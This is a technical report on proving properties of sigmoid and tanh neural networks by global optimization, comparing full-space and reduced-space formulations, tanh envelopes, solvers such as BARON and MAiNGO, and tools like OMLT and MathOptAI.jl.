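# Verifying sigmoid and tanh networks with the global optimization solvers BARON, SCIP, Couenne and MAiNGO

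## Verification as a global optimization problem

A trained neural network is a formula with fixed weights that computes an output from each input using additions, multiplications and a few standard functions. Verifying the network means proving a statement about this formula for every input in some region, for example that a controller never commands more than a certain force, or that a classifier's output stays the same when an image changes slightly. Testing cannot prove such a statement, because a region with even one continuous input contains infinitely many points.

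One way to prove that a statement about a network holds for every input in a region is to find the input where it comes closest to failing and show that it holds there. Finding that input is an optimization problem. For networks with the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, the problem is usually nonconvex, with several local minima of different values. Deterministic global solvers such as BARON, SCIP, Couenne and MAiNGO find the lowest minimum and prove that no other is lower.

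### The network and the query

A feed-forward network passes its input $x$ through a sequence of layers. Put $z^{(0)} = x$. Each hidden layer $k = 1, \dots, K-1$ then computes

$$a^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \varphi\big(a^{(k)}\big),$$

where the matrix $W^{(k)}$ holds the weights and the vector $b^{(k)}$ the biases. Each entry of $a^{(k)}$ is the pre-activation of one neuron, and the activation function $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. The output layer usually has no activation: $N(x) = W^{(K)} z^{(K-1)} + b^{(K)}$. The two activation functions of interest are

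$$\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad \tanh(a) = \frac{e^{a}-e^{-a}}{e^{a}+e^{-a}}.$$

The sigmoid and tanh are both increasing and S-shaped, with the sigmoid running from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1. Since $\tanh(a) = 2\sigma(2a) - 1$, a network that uses one can be converted to use the other by adjusting its weights and biases.

A verification query consists of a box $X$ of allowed inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each, and a margin function $h$ of the network's output that must stay positive on the whole box. For a controller whose output must stay below 5, the margin is $h(x) = 5 - N(x)$. For a classifier that must prefer class $c$ to class $j$, it is $N_c(x) - N_j(x)$, with one query for each rival class. Everything then depends on the number

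$$h^* = \min_{x \in X} h(x).$$

The property holds exactly when $h^* > 0$. Any input in the box with $h(x) \le 0$ is a counterexample.

Reducing a specification to one minimum loses little generality. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) consider the broader question of whether any input and its output together satisfy a given logical condition. They prove that this question reduces to bounding a single network output whenever the condition combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not".

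### What a local search can and cannot settle

Local optimization methods start at some point and follow the slope downhill until no small step lowers the value of $h$. If a run reaches a point with $h(x) \le 0$, evaluating the network there confirms the violation and settles the query. A run that ends at a positive value leaves the query open, because $h$ could still be zero or negative elsewhere.

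Two neurons are enough to see this. Take one input with $-2 \le x \le 2$ and the margin

$$h(x) = 0.4 + \tanh(3x) - \tanh(x).$$

A search that starts at $x = 1$ and moves in small downhill steps stops at the edge of the box, $x = 2$, where $h \approx 0.436$. The global minimum is near $x = -0.42$, where $h \approx -0.054$, so the property fails. If the bias is raised from 0.4 to 0.5, the same search stops at the same edge, where $h \approx 0.536$, but the global minimum is now about 0.046 and the property holds. The search ends at a positive value in both cases, so its result does not show whether the network has a counterexample.

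Running a local search from more starting points improves the odds of finding the global minimum but cannot prove that it has been found. Helmholtz's software description, *MAiNGO*, notes that heuristics such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing are certain to reach the global solution only as the running time goes to infinity. Deterministic global methods finish in finite time, provided the user allows nonzero tolerances. Unlike a local search, they also give a proven lower bound on $h$.

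### Why smooth activations need a different treatment from ReLU

For networks with the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$ there is another exact route. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and a variable $t$ that takes only the values 0 and 1 can select between them. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, give the standard encoding. Write the neuron's output as $r$, add a helper variable $s$, and require

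$$a = r - s, \qquad 0 \le r \le M t, \qquad 0 \le s \le M(1-t),$$

with a constant $M$ larger than $|a|$ can ever be on the box. If $t = 1$, then $s = 0$ and $r = a \ge 0$. If $t = 0$, then $r = 0$ and $a = -s \le 0$. These constraints reproduce ReLU without error, and the whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a class of problems with mature solvers. A network of $N$ such neurons has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, and within each pattern it is linear.

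Sigmoid and tanh are not linear on any interval, since their second derivative vanishes only at $a = 0$. A piecewise-linear approximation can follow the curve closely, but with finitely many segments it always leaves an error, and a proof about the approximate network carries over to the real one only if it accounts for that error. Fang and Serra point out that when the sigmoid appears only on the output neuron, the modeller can drop it because it is monotonic. Comparing $\sigma(a)$ with a threshold $d$ is then equivalent to comparing $a$ with $\ln d - \ln(1-d)$, but this shortcut does not work for sigmoids in the hidden layers.

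Piecewise-linear and smooth networks also differ in whether exact verification is known to be decidable. For piecewise-linear networks, the problem is NP-complete, so it is decidable but computationally hard in the worst case. For networks that can mix sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, Isac and colleagues proved that exact verification is equivalent to a question the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s, whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new derivation of their result.

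A query over a box can be impossible to settle by bounding and search when $h^* = 0$. If $h^*$ is positive, sufficiently fine lower bounds eventually prove it, and if $h^*$ is negative, a sufficiently fine search eventually finds a violating point. If $h^*$ is exactly zero, the lower bounds can keep rising without ever giving an answer. A tolerance removes this problem. *Verisig* (2018), a method for checking systems with neural network controllers, argues that the question for sigmoid networks becomes decidable once every constraint may be violated by a small rational amount, and proves exact decidability for a single hidden layer under mild assumptions on the weights. Global solvers use tolerances of this kind, so the open question of exact decidability does not stop them, but a margin within the tolerance of zero does not support a firm verdict.

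### Factorable functions, relaxations and the gap

Global solvers need the algebraic expression of $h$, and it must be factorable, meaning that it combines finitely many sums, products and functions of one variable, such as the exponential. *Branching and Bounds Tightening Techniques for Non-Convex MINLP* (Belotti, Lee and colleagues, 2008) defines the class recursively: a single variable is factorable, and so are linear combinations, products, quotients and powers of factorable functions, and any one-variable function applied to a factorable function. A sigmoid or tanh network fits this definition because each neuron applies a one-variable function to a weighted sum.

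The Optimization Firm, the company behind BARON, guarantees global optimality only when the domains of all functions are bounded. A verification query meets this condition because its inputs lie in a box, so simple arithmetic can compute an interval that contains each pre-activation.

The lower bound comes from a relaxation, which on a box $B$ is a convex function $\breve h$ with $\breve h(x) \le h(x)$ for every $x$ in $B$. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so an ordinary solver can minimize $\breve h$, and the minimum $L_B$ is a lower bound on $h$ over $B$. *Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization* (Belotti, Kirches and colleagues, 2012) gives a more general definition, in which a relaxation may enlarge the set of allowed points as well as lower the function, and its optimum is still a valid lower bound. Concave relaxations lie above $h$ and give upper bounds in the same way.

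An upper bound $U$ on $h^*$ is easier to get, since the value of $h$ at any allowed point is at least $h^*$. If $L$ is the smallest lower bound among all the boxes that might still contain the minimum, then $L \le h^* \le U$, and the difference $U - L$ is the optimality gap. A solver that stops with a gap of 0.001 has located $h^*$ to within 0.001. Verifying a property often requires less precision, because the property holds if $L$ is positive, however wide the gap.

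The tightness of the bound depends on the size of the box. For the two-neuron example with bias 0.4, the crudest relaxation is a constant, found by minimizing each term separately and adding the results. On the whole box, $\tanh(3x)$ is at least −1 and $-\tanh(x)$ at least −0.964, so $h \ge -1.564$. This is far below the true minimum because no single input makes both terms this low. On the smaller box $1 \le x \le 2$, the same method gives $0.4 + 0.995 - 0.964 = 0.431$, just under the true minimum there of 0.436.

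### Spatial branch-and-bound

Bounds improve as boxes shrink, so spatial branch-and-bound splits the input region into boxes and keeps splitting only those whose bounds are still too weak. Belotti, Lee and colleagues trace work on continuous global optimization by branch-and-bound back to 1969, and the use of symbolic transformations to build relaxations to McCormick in the 1970s. *Volume Formulae for the Convex Hull of the Graph* (2025) still describes relaxation through factorable expressions as the dominant approach.

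For a minimization problem over a box, with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the user chooses, the loop runs as follows.

1. Put the whole box on a list and set $U = +\infty$.
2. Take a box $B$ off the list.
3. Tighten the bounds: shrink the intervals of the variables where this removes no point that could be optimal. If nothing remains of $B$, drop it and go to step 7.
4. Build a relaxation on $B$ and minimize it to obtain $L_B$. Refine the relaxation and solve it again while this still raises $L_B$ noticeably.
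5. Evaluate $h$ at a point of $B$, often one that a local search supplies, and lower $U$ if the value is smaller.
6. If $L_B > U - \varepsilon$, discard $B$, since it cannot improve on the best known value by more than the tolerance. Otherwise choose a variable and a branching point, split $B$ there, and put both parts on the list.
7. If the list is empty, stop and return $U$. Otherwise go back to step 2.

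When the solver terminates, $U$ exceeds $h^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$. For a verification query, the solver can stop early once $U \le 0$ and can discard any box with $L_B > 0$.

In the example with bias 0.4, the constant bounds rule out a counterexample in the right half of the box after three splits. The pieces from 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 2 have lower bounds of 0.155, 0.573, 0.544 and 0.431, all positive. On the left half, a local search from $x = -1$ finds the counterexample, so the solver can stop. With bias 0.5 there is no counterexample, and the boxes around $x = -0.42$ must shrink to a width of about 0.05 before their lower bounds become positive.

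That is tolerable for one input, but with ten inputs a grid that fine would have too many cells to search. The worst-case running time of branch-and-bound also grows exponentially with the number of variables it branches on. Tighter relaxations let the solver discard larger boxes, so much of the effort in these programs goes into tightening them. Belotti, Lee and colleagues observe that branch-and-bound converges without bound tightening, but that an efficient version of it can improve performance dramatically.

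### The four solvers

All four solvers handle mixed-integer nonlinear programs, which can include both nonconvex functions and integer variables. Verifying a sigmoid or tanh network over a box of inputs requires no integer variables, so the solvers branch only on continuous ones.

Nikolaos Sahinidis and his group at the University of Illinois developed BARON (Branch And Reduce Optimization Navigator), which Lipp (2011), in *BARON*, dates to 1991. It is now a closed-source commercial product of The Optimization Firm. There is a small free trial version, but only members of Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and the University System of Georgia can get free academic licences.

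SCIP (Solving Constraint Integer Programs) comes from Zuse Institute Berlin and its partners. It handled mostly linear problems for some years before gaining support for general nonlinear constraints in 2011, according to *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8* (Bestuzheva, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023). SCIP has been under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence since version 8.0.3 of December 2022, and this licence also covers the solver in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025).

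Couenne (Convex Over and Under Envelopes for Nonlinear Estimation) grew out of a collaboration between IBM and Carnegie Mellon that began in 2006. Its project manager, Pietro Belotti, announced the public release in *announcing Couenne, a solver for MINLP problems* (Belotti, 2008). He still maintains the solver, and the open-source foundation COIN-OR distributes it under the Eclipse Public License.

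The process systems engineering group at RWTH Aachen University developed MAiNGO, the McCormick-based Algorithm for mixed-integer Nonlinear Global Optimization, and described it in a 2018 technical report. MAiNGO has an open-source version, and JuMP's Julia package *MAiNGO.jl* installs precompiled binaries that contain only open-source components.

### Surrogate networks and the work before 2018

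Most published work that gives neural networks to these solvers comes from engineering rather than verification. A small network often serves as a surrogate, a fast stand-in for a slow simulation or for a relationship known only from data. Fang and Serra's table of networks inside optimization models ranges from catalyst composition and biodiesel plants to oil wells and power grids. An engineer who wants the operating point with the highest predicted yield minimizes $-N(x)$ over a box of permitted settings. Replacing $-N$ with $h$ turns the problem into a verification query, with the same relaxations and the same search. But the engineer wants the location of the optimum, while a verifier can stop once the sign of $h^*$ is certain, so running times from surrogate studies may overstate how long an easy query takes.

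Most early studies that optimized over neural networks used methods that did not guarantee a global optimum. Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018), in *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, list studies that used local solvers, genetic algorithms or brute-force grids. The exception they name is Smith and colleagues, who in 2013 used BARON on a neural network model of an algae bioreactor. The network had one hidden layer with three neurons. BARON did not offer tanh, so Smith and colleagues had to rewrite it with exponentials.

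Henao considered larger networks in his 2012 doctoral thesis and judged that solvers such as BARON could then handle only small to medium-sized problems. He proposed replacing tanh with a piecewise-linear approximation, which makes the problem easier to solve but inexact. Schweidtmann and Mitsos attributed much of the difficulty to problem size. In the usual formulation, every neuron is a variable, and the solver adds more variables to build the relaxations.

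## Writing the network with all neurons or only the inputs as variables

The full-space formulation makes every neuron value in the network a variable and links the variables by equations. The reduced-space formulation keeps only the inputs as variables and writes the margin as one nested function of them. Both have the same minimum $h^*$, but they differ in size, in where the solver can branch and, for networks with more than one hidden layer, in how tight the lower bounds are.

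### Both formulations written out

Take a network with $n$ inputs and $K$ layers, where layer $k$ has $m_k$ neurons, and a margin that is linear in the output $y = N(x)$, so that $h = c^\top y + d$. The controller limit and the classifier comparison above both have this form. In full space the query reads

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{x,a,z,y}\quad & c^\top y + d\\
\text{subject to}\quad & a^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, && k = 1,\dots,K-1,\\
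& z^{(k)} = \varphi\big(a^{(k)}\big), && k = 1,\dots,K-1,\\
& y = W^{(K)} z^{(K-1)} + b^{(K)}, && z^{(0)} = x \in X.
\end{aligned}$$

With $H = m_1 + \dots + m_{K-1}$ hidden neurons, this model has $n + 2H + m_K$ variables and $2H + m_K$ equations, counting $z^{(0)}$ and $x$ as the same variables. Only $H$ of the equations are nonlinear, and each of those contains two variables. The model has $n$ more variables than equations because the inputs determine all the other variables. Substituting the weighted sums into the activations removes $H$ variables and $H$ equations.

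In reduced space, repeated substitution removes all the equations:

$$\min_{x \in X}\; c^\top\Big(W^{(K)}\varphi\big(W^{(K-1)}\varphi(\cdots\varphi(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)})\cdots) + b^{(K-1)}\big) + b^{(K)}\Big) + d.$$

This model has $n$ variables, however many neurons the network contains.

*Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems* (Parker, Dowson and colleagues, 2024) embeds tanh networks in the problem of dispatching generators in a power grid. Without a network, the model had 1,155 variables. Adding the smallest network, with 50 hidden neurons and 37 outputs, raised this to 1,292 in full space, an increase of $2 \times 50 + 37 = 137$. In reduced space, the model still had 1,155 variables.

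The contrast is larger in the engineering problems that Schweidtmann and Mitsos solved, because their networks have few inputs. Their reduced-space models contain no equations.

| Problem | Networks | Full-space variables | Full-space equations | Reduced-space variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test function with several minima | 1, with 47 hidden neurons | 101 | 99 | 2 |
| Fermentation | 1 small network | 13 | 10 | 3 |
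| Two compressors | 2, each with two hidden layers of 10 | 97 | 96 | 1 |
| Cumene plant | 14, each with 10 to 20 neurons | 794 | 789 | 5 |

For the test function, the formula gives 97 variables and their model has 101. The extra four probably come from scaling the data.

### The query as an objective or as a constraint

The models above put the margin in the objective, so the solver returns a lower and an upper bound on $h^*$. The alternative is to add the constraint $h \le 0$ and minimize a constant. The solver then either finds a point that satisfies all constraints, which is a counterexample, or proves the property by showing that no such point exists. The new constraint is the linear inequality $c^\top y + d \le 0$ in full space and a nonlinear inequality in $x$ in reduced space.

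When $h \le 0$ is a constraint, the solver can use it from the start to shrink intervals. But solvers accept small violations of constraints. *PySCIPOPT-ML* (Turner, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023) gives a default tolerance of $10^{-6}$ for SCIP 9.0. A point where the margin is slightly positive can therefore pass as a counterexample. The objective form is more informative in such cases because it shows how close to zero the margin comes.

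The constraint form also allows other objectives, such as the size of a change to the input. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, searched for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier of handwritten digits assign a chosen wrong digit a probability of at least 60%. A proven lower bound on the size of that change would give a radius within which no such misclassification exists. According to Ceccon, Jalving and colleagues (2022), in *OMLT*, dedicated verifiers can check a fixed radius effectively but cannot search for the smallest change, whereas a general optimization model can express both problems.

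Classifiers often end in a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. A query that only compares two classes can omit the softmax, because it preserves the order of the scores. The margin is then linear in the last layer's output.

### What the solver can do with each

A full-space solver can branch on any neuron. Splitting the interval of a pre-activation at zero is especially useful because tanh is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. On each half, one of the two envelopes is tanh itself and the other is a straight line. The solver can also add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that exclude parts of the relaxation but no true solutions. These inequalities may involve neurons from several layers.

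A solver can tighten bounds through the equations in both directions. If the constraints force some output $z = \tanh(a)$ to be at most 0.5, then $a$ is at most about 0.549, and this limit may tighten the bounds on neurons in the previous layer. Dowson, Parker and Bent (2025) also note in *MathOptAI.jl* that solvers handle the linear equations efficiently and that each nonlinear equation involves only a few variables.

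In exchange, the solver needs bounds on every variable. Schweidtmann and Mitsos count this as a drawback, because tight bounds are hard to provide for some network variables. Valid bounds, at least, are easy to compute. If the outputs of the previous layer lie in $[\ell_j, u_j]$, then

$$b_i + \sum_{w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}\ell_j + \sum_{w_{ij}<0} w_{ij}u_j \;\le\; a_i \;\le\; b_i + \sum_{w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}u_j + \sum_{w_{ij}<0} w_{ij}\ell_j,$$

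and applying the activation to both ends gives the interval of $z_i$. These intervals are often too wide, because the formula lets every incoming value take its worst case independently. A neuron with bias zero that receives 50 tanh outputs, each with a weight of size 0.2, can get an interval as wide as $[-10, 10]$ even if its pre-activation never leaves $[-2, 2]$. The envelopes on the wider interval are much looser.

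A reduced-space solver branches only on the inputs, so for a network with two inputs and hundreds of neurons, the search stays in two dimensions. A full-space solver could also branch only on the inputs, since shrinking the input box eventually shrinks every neuron interval to a point, but a general-purpose solver may branch on neuron variables too. The upper bound is also simpler to obtain in reduced space. Every $x$ in the box is an allowed point, so one evaluation of the network gives a valid $U$, whereas a full-space point must satisfy all $2H + m_K$ equations to within a tolerance.

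Schweidtmann and Mitsos warn that relaxations can become weak as they pass through a large network in reduced space. How much they weaken depends on the network's depth and on the signs of its weights.

### One hidden layer: the same bound

With one hidden layer and a linear output, the margin has the form $h(x) = d' + \sum_i c_i\,\varphi(a_i(x))$, where each pre-activation $a_i$ is linear in $x$. Let $\breve\varphi_i$ and $\hat\varphi_i$ be the convex and concave envelopes of the activation on the interval of $a_i$. The full-space relaxation replaces the equation $z_i = \varphi(a_i)$ by

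$$\breve\varphi_i(a_i) \le z_i \le \hat\varphi_i(a_i).$$

For a fixed $x$, the values $z_i$ do not restrict one another. The minimum therefore takes the lower limit wherever $c_i > 0$ and the upper limit wherever $c_i < 0$:

$$\breve h(x) = d' + \sum_{c_i>0} c_i\,\breve\varphi_i(a_i(x)) + \sum_{c_i<0} c_i\,\hat\varphi_i(a_i(x)).$$

McCormick's rule for composed functions gives the same expression in reduced space, so the two formulations have the same lower bound when they use the same envelopes on the same intervals.

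For the earlier example $h(x) = 0.4 + \tanh(3x) - \tanh(x)$ on $-2 \le x \le 2$, both give a lower bound of about −0.41, which is much better than the −1.564 from constant bounds but still well below the true minimum of −0.054. The gap remains because the sum of two envelopes is generally not the envelope of the sum.

In practice the bounds can still differ, because solvers usually replace the curved relaxation by a linear program. If a full-space solver puts $r$ tangent lines under each of $m$ convex activation terms, its linear program has $rm$ inequalities for those terms. The same bound written in $x$ alone is the maximum of up to $r^m$ linear functions, one for each choice of a line per neuron, and a reduced-space solver can practically include only a few of these. The version of MAiNGO that Schweidtmann and Mitsos tested linearized the relaxation at the centre of each box.

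### Deeper networks: one neuron, two values

The equality no longer holds with a second hidden layer. Let $u_i$ be the output of neuron $i$ in the first hidden layer, and let $\breve u_i(x)$ and $\hat u_i(x)$ be its lower and upper relaxations. Neuron $j$ in the second layer receives $\sum_i w_{ji}u_i + b_j$, and its output has coefficient $c_j$ in the margin. If $c_j$ is positive, a lower bound requires the smallest possible pre-activation, so McCormick's rule uses $\breve u_i$ where $w_{ji}$ is positive and $\hat u_i$ where it is negative. If $c_j$ is negative, the choices are reversed.

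So when $c_j w_{ji}$ is positive for one second-layer neuron and negative for another, the reduced-space relaxation uses two different values of $u_i$ at the same input. In full space $u_i$ is a single variable and can take only one value at a time. Write $g_j(u)$ for the relaxed contribution of neuron $j$ to the margin, and $U(x)$ for the set of all $u$ with $\breve u_i(x) \le u_i \le \hat u_i(x)$. Then

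$$\min_{u \in U(x)} \sum_j g_j(u) \;\ge\; \sum_j \min_{u \in U(x)} g_j(u),$$

with the full-space relaxation on the left and the reduced-space relaxation on the right, up to the constant $d'$. The two sides are equal if, for each $i$, all the products $c_j w_{ji}$ have the same sign. Schweidtmann and Mitsos proved that the envelopes of tanh are strictly increasing, so in that case every $g_j$ is smallest at the same end of the interval for $u_i$. Trained networks with dense layers usually mix signs, and then the inequality can be strict.

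Three neurons are enough to see the difference. Put a tanh neuron in front of the earlier pair and raise the bias to 0.6:

$$z = \tanh(x), \qquad h = 0.6 + \tanh(3z) - \tanh(z), \qquad -2 \le x \le 2.$$

The true minimum is about 0.146, so the property holds. With activation envelopes on the whole box, the full-space bound is about 0.046, which proves the property without splitting. The reduced-space bound is about −0.283. It occurs at $x \approx -0.38$, where the relaxation uses $z = -0.42$ in $\tanh(3z)$ and $z = -0.02$ in $\tanh(z)$, while the true value of $z$ is −0.36.

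This agrees with the general theory of the two methods. For functions built from sums and one-variable functions, auxiliary variables and McCormick relaxations give equal bounds if no intermediate term occurs more than once. If a term recurs and all its occurrences share one auxiliary variable, the auxiliary-variable bound is at least as tight and can be tighter. *Tighter McCormick Relaxations through Subgradient Propagation* (2017) notes that most techniques for improving auxiliary-variable relaxations should in theory carry over to McCormick relaxations, but that hardly any algorithms existed for improving them directly. The paper proposes one that tightens the final McCormick relaxation without adding variables.

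A tighter bound per box does not necessarily make the full-space formulation faster. The solver may need fewer boxes, but each one requires a larger linear program, and the solver may split on neurons that matter little.

### Exposing some of the neurons

A modeller can also turn only some of the neurons into variables. In the three-neuron example, making $z$ a variable alongside $x$ and leaving the rest nested gives the same bound as the full-space model, 0.046. This model has two variables and one equation, while the full-space model has eight variables and seven equations.

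By the same argument, making a hidden neuron's output a variable can tighten the relaxation only if that output reaches the margin along several paths with opposite signs. Neurons in the last hidden layer have only one path, because each enters the linear output once. Pre-activations need no variables either, since they are linear in the previous layer's outputs. For a network with 2 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output, the full-space formulation has 83 variables. Keeping only the inputs and the first hidden layer's outputs as variables reduces this to 22 and gives the same relaxation, provided the intervals and envelopes are the same.

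Some equations remain even in reduced space. Suppose network $A$ computes $u = A(x, v)$ and network $B$ feeds its result back as $v = B(u)$, as in a chemical plant that recycles material or a controller in a steady-state loop with a learned model of its machine. Substitution gives

$$v = B(A(x, v)),$$

which still contains $v$ on both sides. The model must keep $v$ as a variable and this line as a constraint. Schweidtmann and Mitsos point to such recycles between networks as a case where reduced space cannot remove every equation, and mention extensions of McCormick relaxations to implicitly defined functions as an option. A loop unrolled over a fixed number of time steps avoids the difficulty, because each step then depends only on earlier ones.

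### What the modelling tools produce

Writing thousands of neuron equations by hand is slow and invites mistakes, so several open-source packages generate them from a trained network.

| Tool | Works with | Formulations for smooth networks | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMLT | Python; many solvers through Pyomo | Full space or reduced space | Sigmoid, tanh, softplus |
| MeLOn | C++; MAiNGO | Reduced space | Sigmoidal functions such as tanh |
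| PySCIPOpt-ML | Python; SCIP | Full space | Sigmoid, tanh |
| MathOptAI.jl | Julia; many solvers through JuMP | Full space, reduced space or gray box | Sigmoid, tanh and others |

OMLT has a separate class for each formulation, so a user can easily switch between them. Its reduced-space class builds one constraint for each network output. OMLT also has three formulations for ReLU networks.

*MeLOn* (Schweidtmann, Netze and Mitsos, 2020) provides C++ models of feed-forward networks and other predictors for use in MAiNGO. The envelopes of the activation functions are in MC++, the library that computes MAiNGO's relaxations. Ceccon and colleagues describe MeLOn's output as a reduced-space formulation.

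Turner and colleagues explain that PySCIPOpt-ML adds sigmoid and tanh to SCIP directly as nonlinear expressions, so these activations need no piecewise-linear approximation. For ReLU, the package offers either the encoding with a large constant or one that needs no bounds on the neurons.

MathOptAI.jl, which reached version 1.0 on 31 August 2026, uses the full-space formulation by default, and the option `reduced_space = true` produces a nested expression instead (Dowson, Kof and Parker, 2026, *MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released*). JuMP's example embeds a sigmoid network with 784 inputs in a single call to `add_predictor`. The package also propagates bounds from the inputs to the new variables. Dowson and colleagues call these bounds redundant in theory but often helpful to the solver.

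A network can also be written with only some of its neurons as variables. According to MathOptAI.jl's *API Reference*, a network's inputs may be variables, constants or nonlinear expressions, and the package can apply its reduced-space wrapper to individual predictors. A user can therefore add the first layer in full space and the remaining layers as one expression.

A reduced-space model does not guarantee that the solver branches only on the inputs. BARON, for example, uses the auxiliary variable method, which introduces new variables for the intermediate terms of a nested expression. It can thus rebuild much of the full-space model internally, and if it does not detect that two terms are the same neuron, it gives them separate variables. To keep both the search and the relaxation in the input variables, the solver itself must use McCormick relaxations, as MAiNGO does.

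Expanding the formula can also make it very large. In a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, the formula for one output contains expressions for 20 third-layer neurons. Each of these contains expressions for 20 second-layer neurons, and each of those contains expressions for 20 first-layer neurons. Without shared subexpressions, the formula has $20^3 = 8{,}000$ copies of first-layer neurons, although the first layer has only 20 neurons.

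### Very large networks in a local solver

The gray-box option in MathOptAI.jl gives the solver the network's inputs and outputs but not its formula. The solver calls outside software, such as PyTorch, to compute the network's values and derivatives at each point it tries. This suits the local solver IPOPT, which doesn't need the formula because each step solves a linear system built from first and second derivatives.

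Parker, Dowson and colleagues tested how far this scales. Their 2024 study used the power-grid problem with tanh networks of about 7,000 to 592 million trained parameters. Their 2025 study repeated the grid problem and added the digit classifiers, with up to 274 million parameters. They call the formulation "reduced-space" in the later study, but it is a gray box in this report's terms because it hides the network's internal structure from the solver.

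| Year and time limit | Problem and formulation | Largest network solved | Time without GPU | Time with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 10 hours | Grid, full space | 578,000 parameters | 699 s | – |
| 2024, 10 hours | Grid, reduced space | 25,000 parameters | 1,125 s | – |
| 2024, 10 hours | Grid, gray box | 592 million parameters | 748 s | 15 s |
| 2025, 5 hours | Digits, full space | 5 million parameters | 11,536 s | – |
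| 2025, 5 hours | Digits, gray box | 274 million parameters | 45 s | 3 s |
| 2025, 5 hours | Grid, full space | 4 million parameters | 8,858 s | – |
| 2025, 5 hours | Grid, gray box | 592 million parameters | 144 s | 3 s |

The formulations failed for different reasons. In 2024 the full-space model crashed at 7 million parameters, probably because the linear system needed too much memory. The true reduced-space model ran out of memory at 578,000 parameters and exceeded the ten-hour limit at 7 million. Its bottlenecks were the computation of second derivatives and JuMP's practice of writing each matrix product as a sum of separate terms. In 2025 the full-space models exceeded the five-hour limit at 18 million parameters for the digits and 68 million for the grid.

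For the largest grid network, a graphics processor made the gray box 50 times faster in the 2024 study and 48 times faster in the 2025 study. When Parker and colleagues approximated the second derivatives in 2024, the speed-up was 17-fold and the solution took one second, about 2.5 times as long as the grid problem without a network. The 2025 paper reports a 9-fold speed-up for the largest digit classifier, although its rounded times of 45 and 3 seconds suggest a larger one.

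Local solvers have since become faster on the full-space formulation. *Exploiting block triangular submatrices in KKT systems* (Parker, Garcia and Bent, 2026) uses the network's layer structure to solve the linear systems in an interior point method, the type of algorithm IPOPT uses. For the largest tanh and sigmoid networks tested, with 9 to 18 million parameters, this was 2.9 to 15 times as fast as established methods. The method reduces the time each step of a local search takes, but it does not provide a lower bound.

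None of these runs proves a global optimum. In the 2025 results for the digit classifier with 5 million parameters, IPOPT stopped at an image change of size 6.1 in full space and 5.9 with the gray box. Both models describe the same problem, so 6.1 is not the global minimum, and 5.9 may not be either.

A global solver builds its relaxations from the algebraic expression, so the obstacle is the missing formula, not the solver's speed. Parker and colleagues give this as the reason their 2025 formulation is unsuitable for global optimization. They suggest passing convex bounds on the network, such as those from the verification method CROWN, to a global solver. Even with such bounds, the solver would still have 784 inputs to branch on in the digit problem.

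## Expressing and relaxing tanh and sigmoid

The activations are the only nonlinear parts of a network, so the bound on the margin depends heavily on how the solver relaxes them. A solver with tanh in its library can use the envelopes, which are the tightest convex and concave bounds on an interval. Other solvers need tanh written with exponentials, and the relaxation of that formula is much looser. On the interval from −1 to 2, for example, the envelopes bound tanh(0) between −0.20 and 0.05, while the relaxation of one of the better exponential formulas bounds it between −0.73 and 0.90.

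### The envelopes of tanh

The envelopes on $[\ell, u]$ are tanh and a chord unless $\ell < 0 < u$. When $\ell < 0 < u$, the convex envelope follows the curve from $\ell$ to some point $t$, then a straight line to the endpoint $(u, \tanh u)$. The line must be tangent to the curve at $t$. A flatter line would make the slope drop at $t$, so the function would not be convex, and a steeper line from $t$ would miss the endpoint or give a looser bound than necessary.

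Schweidtmann and Mitsos derive the envelope from a construction that McCormick published in 1976:

$$\breve\varphi(x) = \begin{cases} \tanh x, & x \le t,\\[2pt] \tanh u - (1-\tanh^2 t)(u - x), & x > t,\end{cases}
\qquad 1-\tanh^2 t = \frac{\tanh u - \tanh t}{u-t}, \quad t \le 0.$$

The left side of the second equation is the slope of tanh at $t$, and the right side is the slope of the line from $t$ to the endpoint. If the solution $t$ lies to the left of $\ell$, the interval contains no tangent point, and the convex envelope is the chord from $\ell$ to $u$. The concave envelope is the mirror image. It follows a line from $(\ell, \tanh \ell)$ to a tangent point $s \ge 0$ and then the curve. If $s$ lies beyond $u$, the concave envelope is also the chord.

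No simple formula gives $t$, so MAiNGO finds it with Newton's method. Multiplying out the tangent condition gives

$$g(t) = (1-\tanh^2 t)(u-t) - \tanh u + \tanh t = 0, \qquad g'(t) = -2\tanh t\,(1-\tanh^2 t)(u-t).$$

The derivative of $g$ is positive for negative $t$, so $g$ is increasing there. Since $g$ is negative far to the left and equals $u - \tanh u > 0$ at zero, $g(t) = 0$ has exactly one negative solution.

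Take $\ell = -1$ and $u = 2$. Starting from $t = -1$, Newton's method moves to −0.757 and then to −0.770, which is correct to three decimals. The slope there is 0.5816, so at $x = 0$ the convex envelope has the value

$$0.9640 - 2 \times 0.5816 \approx -0.199.$$

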